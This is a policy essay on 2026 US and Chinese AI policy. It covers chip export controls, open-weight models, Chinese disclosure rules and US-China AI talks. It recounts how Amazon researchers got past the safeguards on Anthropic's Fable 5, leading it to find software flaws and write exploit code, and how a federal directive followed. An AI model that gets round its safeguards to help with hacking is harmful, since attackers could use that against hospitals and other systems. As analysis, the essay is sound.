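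As of early December 2026, compulsory testing still seems to have been only a proposal. In July, the Congressional Research Service mentioned both a discussion draft on testing and transparency and a bill that would require some models to be evaluated before deployment. The September accord allows for the possibility that its promises will one day become law.

### Trump on guardrails and China

Trump's public statements shifted back and forth that autumn, but he kept returning to the US lead over China. In September he called Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax", he said, suggesting that China might be among those who benefited from the fear. He also rejected Amodei's proposal for a slowdown that month, but signed the accord on the 29th.

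Trump's tone was milder in a CBS interview in early November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails", he said, and he was open to working with Democrats on them. But he did not want regulations to put America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes him as saying that "China has no guardrails". That is wrong, because China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023.

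On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

The two November statements are compatible if he uses "guardrails" to mean voluntary measures like the accord. In that case, his policy had not changed since September. His offer to the Democrats suggests he might accept a narrow law, since companies can make voluntary promises without Congress. He has not said what such a law should contain.

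He is much less opposed to compulsion when it applies to foreign customers, as the new licensing rule for data centres abroad shows.

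## Selling or withholding chips and models

An American company that sells AI chips to China earns money but also helps its country's main rival train better models, which can shorten the American lead. Export policy is therefore the hardest test of whether a state can pursue both commercial speed and defensive advantage. Since 2022, Washington has gone from trying to keep advanced chips out of China to licensing the sale of some. In June 2026, it also applied export controls to finished models for the first time, cutting off allies as well as rivals.

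### From the largest possible lead to licensed sales

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in explaining the aim of export controls that America now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other fields. Earlier governments had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. Toner values a lead for the time it gives defenders, so in her view a lead can be long enough. Sullivan's aim has no such limit, and an official who accepts it has a reason to refuse any sale that helps China catch up.

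The following month the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It later extended the controls to countries that might pass chips on to China. In January 2025, in its last days, it issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and everyone else faced a cap on imported computing power. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Allies in the middle tier objected, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

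By then the Commerce Department was also telling Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in private letters that it needed licences for certain sales to China. In mid-2025 the department cleared the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. That December, Trump said he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to allow sales of the much more capable H200. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which still could not be sold to China.

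In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and buyers have to follow screening rules. The chips also have to pass through the United States, where an outside laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% tariff. This requirement reportedly made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips.

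### Two arguments about chips

The case for selling is that Chinese companies will buy American chips if they can and then find it hard to switch to Chinese ones, and that the revenue will pay for research that keeps American chips ahead. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said that controlled sales would strengthen America's technology industry.

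The case for withholding chips assumes that a shortage of compute limits the models Chinese firms can train, that China cannot soon make enough good chips of its own, and that export controls keep out most foreign ones. If all three are true, refusing a sale lengthens the lead over China.

The number of chips a company has strongly affects how long it takes to train a large model. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a company with 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the diffusion rule. A company with 75,000 would need about 39 days. Large clusters usually work less efficiently, so the true difference is somewhat smaller, but a company that can finish in six weeks can also try again if a run fails.

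### What reached China

In May 2026, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government. In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case.

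By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* takes these figures from a Reuters report that cites anonymous sources. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales, or the figure may be too high.

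The revenue did little for American research, because Nvidia can afford its research without China. It was about 2% of Nvidia's sales that quarter, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the company's total profit at $65.3 billion. Huang has said the Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion a year, but winning all of it would add only about 11% to Nvidia's sales at the current pace.

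The premise about dependence has a different weakness, which is that Beijing also foresees this dependence and restricts imports of American chips to prevent it. It supports Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic chipmakers, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips already dominate the home market. But *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the H200 is still better than the domestic chips available to Chinese AI firms. If so, Beijing's import limits are slowing Chinese AI firms to help Chinese chipmakers, which partly achieves what Sullivan wanted.

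### Whether withholding chips works

Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the chip controls a failure because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. But the lag of open-weight models has not shrunk on Epoch AI's general index, though it has in the British tests of hacking ability. A narrower gap also doesn't by itself prove that the controls did nothing, because nobody can observe how short the lag would have been if Chinese firms had been free to buy every chip they wanted.

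Some buyers also evaded the controls. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using such chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

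The study of these patterns is awkward for both sides because it suggests that smuggling or foreign data centres can defeat the controls, but also that Chinese developers still want American chips enough to go to great trouble to get them. But AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* mentions a Chinese model from June 2026 that may match Mythos at hacking and whose developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. If that is right, chip controls can no longer prevent China from building at least one kind of dangerous model, though a shortage of chips can still limit how many such models it trains and how many people can use them.

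Enforcement has been inconsistent. In July the Commerce Department's export-control bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But S&P Global (2026) cites a CSIS finding that the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest pause since 2008. Meanwhile, Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, three anonymous sources told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

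On the whole, the controls have probably slowed China, because Chinese firms would otherwise have far more compute. But the resulting lead is much smaller than it could have been, and Chinese firms have found ways to get more out of the compute they have.

### Where chip policy stood in late 2026

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and the company's business in China was under heavy scrutiny. Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said, "National security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

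The day before, the Commerce Department had issued its rule on data centres abroad. Chinese companies had been renting chips there that nobody could lawfully sell them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent has an interest in making the rule look harmful, but it would have little reason to complain if it had enough good chips at home.

Renting out chips arguably serves American interests better than selling them, because it earns revenue while preserving some leverage. American officials can order a data centre in Malaysia to stop serving a Chinese customer, but they cannot take back an H200 that is already in Shenzhen. However, a customer can finish training a model before its access is cut off, and keep the weights.

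By the end of November the United States still allowed vetted Chinese companies to buy H200s, but few sales had resulted. Nvidia was not shipping the chips, and Beijing was not letting many in. Washington had also made it harder to rent chips abroad and still banned exports of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips, and Chinese companies evidently felt these restrictions.

### Complete systems for allies

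Selling to allies creates less conflict between the two aims, because an ally's data centre does not usually shorten America's lead over China. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which carries out the Action Plan's promise to export the whole American stack. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

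The White House presents the packages as a way for other countries to gain control over their own AI. "They build it; it's yours," Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, as quoted in Muhaj and Kennedy's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (2026). That is fairly accurate for buildings and chips but less so for a closed model, because the buyer still depends on an American company for access and that company needs its government's permission.

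Muhaj and Kennedy favour exports but think Washington has focused too much on the most advanced systems. Most foreign customers want affordable models that work in local languages and on limited infrastructure, so Muhaj and Kennedy propose cheaper models, including secure open-weight ones, along with government finance and a role for local telecom and software companies. In March 2026 they also warned that governments do not build critical systems on a supplier whose access rules are unstable. The Commerce Department provided an example of such instability three months later.

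### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking and went on general sale. According to CEPA, American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 beforehand, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had not objected to the launch.

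Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m. in Washington, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model.

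American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It also covered every foreign customer. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

By then, the rules for chips were in one respect looser than the rules for models. The US had allowed ByteDance, in Beijing, to buy thousands of H200s, while a British engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence to use the model they had helped build.

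Negotiations reached an impasse the following Tuesday. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of approved American organisations, and exempted the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it was withdrawn. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

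#### Stated and disputed reasons

Lutnick's letter did not mention hacking or Amazon, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. In July, Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

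Anthropic disputes that there was much risk. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including one of its own small, older models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. It also says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but nearly 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls.

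Officials may have had other reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account of a dispute over Glasswing's partners. The government had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is true, Amazon's finding probably prompted the directive without being its main cause. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military contracts makes a political motive hard to rule out, although nobody has shown one.

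#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product. The department had used such letters for Nvidia's chips, but never for access to a running model. Unlike ordinary licence applications, the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which removes a safeguard. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

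Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was lawful. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the authority plausible. The main doubt is whether a foreigner who sends a question to a server in America has received an export, since the model's weights never leave the server. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the answers could be the controlled technology, but objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to make. The question is still open because the government lifted the controls after less than three weeks.

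### Whether the directive lengthened any lead

The directive could have lengthened America's lead over China only if Chinese developers needed access to Fable 5 to make progress. They had access for three days before the ban and regained it nineteen days later. Even if all their progress had depended on copying the model, the directive would have gained America nineteen days. Most of their progress probably did not depend on copying it, so the gain was likely close to zero.

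It also took a tool away from defenders, which is the opposite of staged access. Glasswing's American partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer. If defenders normally repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days, as in the earlier illustration, they would repair about 15% of them in two weeks, and a complete stop of that length would leave those systems unrepaired. The actual loss was much smaller, because repairs were already far behind discovery and maintainers could keep working through the backlog.

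The directive produced better safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. It might have agreed to most of this without a worldwide shutdown, since it already worked with government testers. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau can restrict who gets their models if they stay out of the voluntary review under Order 14409. That makes them more likely to cooperate, but it also makes the review less voluntary.

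#### Sales and trust

The direct cost was probably modest. A model that adds $10 billion a year in sales, as in the earlier example, adds about $520 million in nineteen days. Anthropic may have lost much less, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could fall back on an older Claude model. But some businesses had already built the new models into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

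The loss of trust could do more harm, because it affects every American supplier. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the ban showed other countries that America could withhold its models at will, and that they may turn to Chinese models instead. Even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. There is less evidence of how many customers left. Chinese models had been gaining users long before June, so their later growth cannot simply be attributed to the directive. Still, a foreign ministry deciding what to build on for the next ten years will probably remember the directive longer than Anthropic's customers will.

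#### Why open-weight models escape

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic controlled the servers, but a government cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Even the diffusion rule controlled only the weights of closed models. In the 1990s, the United States similarly tried to limit the spread of strong encryption by classifying it as a munition and restricting its export. Knowledge of it spread through academic papers and open-source software, and officials had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

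On 13 June, the day after the letter, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a response to the ban. Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight, so the ban affected at most the release date and the marketing, which promised access without borders. Even so, customers who had just lost Fable 5 could download a capable replacement that American officials could not withdraw.

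The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes a sensible test. Before restricting a closed American model, the government should show that no open-weight or foreign model already has the capability it is worried about. By Anthropic's account, the June directive would have failed this test. A ban on Mythos 5's full hacking ability might have passed, because no open-weight model had reached that level in June. However, Anthropic was already limiting Mythos 5 to selected partners.

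Chip controls are the only American export controls that affect foreign open-weight models, because developers need compute to train them. China Books Review's *Before parity* therefore predicts pressure to tighten chip controls in order to delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. It suggests that Washington could offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint. Chinese defenders could then repair their own software early, while Beijing would have to give up something it wants. The offer would be difficult for an administration that suspended a model worldwide, by some accounts partly because it feared a China-linked group had used it.

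## China's account of leadership and its defences

China limits imports of American chips even though its AI firms want them, because its leaders want an industry that no foreign government can cut off. They want good models too, but their plans focus mostly on getting factories, schools and ministries to use AI. Chinese law strictly regulates what AI services tell the public and who learns of software flaws first, but it regulates models that are good at hacking much less.

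### What Beijing counts as success

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus policy, which sets out how AI should spread through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its main numerical targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

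The State Council did not explain how to calculate the AI adoption rate that it wants to pass 70% by 2027. China could meet that target without much change in how people work if a phone with a built-in assistant counts, but the target is extremely ambitious if a factory counts only when AI agents run part of its production. Local officials who want to report success have a reason to prefer the easier count.

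The National People's Congress adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, call for AI in every kind of industry and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of its industrial use. This is close to Ding's theory that countries rise by spreading a technology across their economies. But the party has not given up on the frontier, since it also wants "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

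Abroad, Beijing presents AI as something countries should share and govern together. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China published an action plan that promotes open-source development and help for poorer countries. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). These proposals also serve China's commercial interests, since a country that accepts Chinese training and infrastructure will probably use Chinese models.

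### Why open weights suit a country short of chips

Firms need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that meeting existing demand used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. He put the chance that a Chinese firm would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

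A firm that publishes its model's weights lets customers supply their own chips. If a thousand organisations each ran Kimi K3 on 64 chips, they would use 64,000 chips that Moonshot did not have to buy. That is close to the 75,000 H200s that Washington allows each approved Chinese company.

Open weights also help with AI Plus. A manufacturer in Chongqing can adapt a published model to its machines for a small fraction of the cost of training one. A foreign bank that would never send its records to a server in Hangzhou may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. Beijing is largely encouraging a strategy that Chinese firms had already chosen. The AI Plus policy supports open-source communities, but firms decide for themselves what to publish, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed.

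#### The cost to China's own defenders

Once a firm publishes a model's weights, people who want to attack Chinese hospitals can download them too. China's defenders have less time to prepare than America's because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so most have to wait for a Chinese model with the same ability. If its developer publishes the weights two weeks after launch, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, defenders have at most a two-week head start over criminals and none over American intelligence agencies.

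Assuming again that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, defenders in China would repair about 15% in two weeks, compared with 75% in four months.

Chinese defenders also benefit from other people's repairs. Many Chinese computers run Linux and FFmpeg, for example, and can install the fixes that Glasswing produced. Suppose half of a Chinese hospital's software flaws are in shared software, which American defenders started repairing four months before the Chinese model appeared. The other half are in Chinese software that only Chinese defenders search. By the time criminals have the weights, about 53% of the flaws remain overall, including 21% of those in shared software and 85% of those in Chinese software. The proportions are invented, but Beijing has been replacing foreign software in government offices and state companies, so the share of flaws in Chinese software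 is likely to grow.

China thus faces the same conflict between commercial speed and defensive advantage, but mainly when a firm publishes a model's weights rather than when it launches the model. A Chinese firm could give the country's defenders much more time by selling access for four months before publishing the weights. But during those months it would have to serve all its customers from its own servers, using chips it is short of.

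### Who hears about software flaws first

Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless officials have assessed the case. They may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore report an unpublished Firefox flaw to Mozilla but cannot lawfully send it to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse.

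The ministry takes early notice seriously. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to keep records, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry heard about the flaw from someone else two weeks later and suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, although the two-day duty formally applies only to a product's maker.

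A ministry that hears about flaws this early can warn hospitals and press companies to write patches. American officials rely much more on companies to volunteer such information. But China's ministry also accumulates unpatched flaws. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, concluded that the system gives China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, access to the reported flaws. The agency can then use a flaw for spying while Chinese users are still exposed to it, a temptation the NSA also faces.

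AI increases both the benefits and the dangers of this system. If Chinese companies use AI to find flaws and repair them as slowly as open-source maintainers have repaired the ones Anthropic reported, the ministry will hold details of thousands of unrepaired flaws at any time. Anyone who broke into its database would get those details too.

Other Chinese rules push organisations to take security seriously. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within an hour. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and supports the use of AI in cyber defence. These legal duties are stronger than those of most American organisations, but it is hard to find evidence that they have led Chinese hospitals to patch their computers faster.

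### Does China restrict dangerous models?

China does have guardrails for chatbots, contrary to Trump's claim that it "has no guardrails". Since August 2023, a firm that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The national standard for such services lists 31 risks, most of which concern a model's output or training data. Its tests require a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

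These tests can delay a launch, but they offer little protection against hacking. A model could refuse every question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and still write a working exploit for a browser. The rules for public services also exempt firms that use a model only for research or for their own work.

Chinese officials are aware of the danger. An earlier version of the standard, from 2024, told developers to pay attention to the risk that AI could write malware or help people make biological and chemical weapons, but did not require them to test for it. In September 2025 a body under China's internet regulator published a voluntary framework that also covers loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, is also voluntary and proposes limits on dangerous capabilities,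 including hacking.

GLM-5.3 is the best practical test of this. Z.ai published the weights after holding them back for only two weeks, so any Chinese rule against publishing models this good at hacking did not prevent the release. Trump's claim is therefore much closer to the truth for open-weight models that are good at hacking than for AI in general.

China's lack of a compulsory test of hacking ability is still a poor argument against American rules, because the United States has no such test either. China's government has at least as much power over its firms as the US government has over American ones. Neither country has published a rule setting the level of hacking ability at which a developer must hold back a model.

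There is little evidence about how China has responded to models like Mythos Preview. Officials may have asked Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3, or the company may have decided on its own. It is also unclear how many flaws Z.ai's security partners repaired during those two weeks, since nobody seems to publish totals like Anthropic's. If Beijing quietly told a firm to keep a stronger model private, outsiders would probably not find out. The lack of a public rule is therefore only weak evidence that officials do nothing.

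### Slowing down and the idea of a race

Beijing has good reasons to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, although the state newspaper that attacked it did not speak for the whole government. Amodei wants tighter chip controls alongside a coordinated slowdown, so by accepting, China would in effect be agreeing to stay behind. A slowdown at the frontier would do little harm to AI Plus, since Chinese factories have plenty of existing models to adopt, but it would make it harder for Chinese firms to catch up.

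Chinese officials prefer to talk about safety without mentioning speed. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, President Xi Jinping said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control". He called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which countries can adopt without slowing the building of models.

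Chinese state media also criticise the idea that AI is a race. Edemilson Paraná, a Brazilian social scientist writing in the state magazine Beijing Review (*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, 2026), argues that talk of a race can produce one. If each side assumes that restraint will let the other get ahead, both have reason to speed up. American restrictions lead China to rely on itself, and the resulting Chinese advances persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. He points out that American firms also use talk of a race to argue for data centres and lighter regulation.

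This account fairly describes how rivalry can reinforce itself, and it explains part of the American behaviour discussed earlier, but it also applies to Beijing. A party that wants to seize the commanding heights is competing, even if its magazines call it something else. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Lin's estimate of the chance of overtaking OpenAI shows that Chinese engineers also think about who is ahead.

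Some of China's most respected scientists want firmer limits than their government does. In March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin and other researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In October 2025 Yao also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

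Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while America keeps its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). American officials would probably not dispute this. After the November talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

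### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold formal talks on governing AI. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This may explain why Bessent leads the American side.

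#### The September texts

Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments then published accounts of what they had agreed. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House gave a similar account, adding that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", although China's foreign ministry continued to use "AI".

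The hotline could be useful if an AI system attacks something without human orders. If agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls the hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases.

But the White House text does not define "incident", as Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu, also quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. Even a good hotline helps only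 after something has gone wrong, so it gives hospitals no extra time to prepare.

The two governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. China wants a larger role for the UN, while Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, says dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

#### Testing practices

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November. In prepared remarks, he said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned keeping human judgement in command and having a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

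An exchange of testing practices could help defenders if it led Chinese developers to check for hacking ability before they publish weights. It would also be awkward, because a good test reveals to the other side what one's own models can do, and some of the best test material is unpatched flaws. The American test under Order 14409 is classified, and Chinese law restricts what researchers may tell foreigners about flaws. Comparing how they run tests would be easier for the two sides than sharing the tests.

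#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also mentioned an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

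On the American side, Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding is broader but less precise.

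Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI but did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This seems to contradict his speech in Shenzhen the day before if he opposed "robust regulation" there, as Business Standard quotes him. Daily Sabah and VOA both quote him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" instead. If they are right, Trump was objecting to international bodies, and an agreement between two presidents would be consistent with that.

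| Commitment | Where it comes from | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' September texts | Topics and results |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September texts | What counts as an incident, and whether the channel works |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's prepared remarks, as an expectation | Whether China agreed, and what each side would share |
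| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent on television | What counts as human involvement, and how anyone would check |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump at a press briefing | Nearly everything |

None of the written commitments requires a firm in either country to test a model, delay it or keep its weights private. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

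The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government seems to have published any results by early December. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In a modest version, each government would warn the other before a firm in its country publishes a model with new hacking abilities. At the repair rate assumed earlier, defenders in both countries with 60 days' notice and early access to the model could halve the number of vulnerable systems before criminals could download the model. Chinese developers would have to wait longer before release than they do now, and Beijing would have to persuade them that the chips justified the delay.

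## States that depend on other countries' models

A country without a frontier developer cannot delay a model's release or give its own defenders early access. Attackers can still use the newest models against its hospitals, through stolen accounts or downloaded weights. Its security teams can lawfully use the best closed models only while a foreign government allows it, and the June 2026 directive showed allies that this permission can be withdrawn in an evening.

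Woodward and Rogoyski count every country except the United States and China as dependent to some degree. These countries don't lose sales of frontier models by being careful, but they have to divide their money between building a domestic AI industry, getting access to foreign models and repairing their own computers. Access can also require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates, which wants a five-gigawatt AI campus, had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

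### Britain pays for early knowledge

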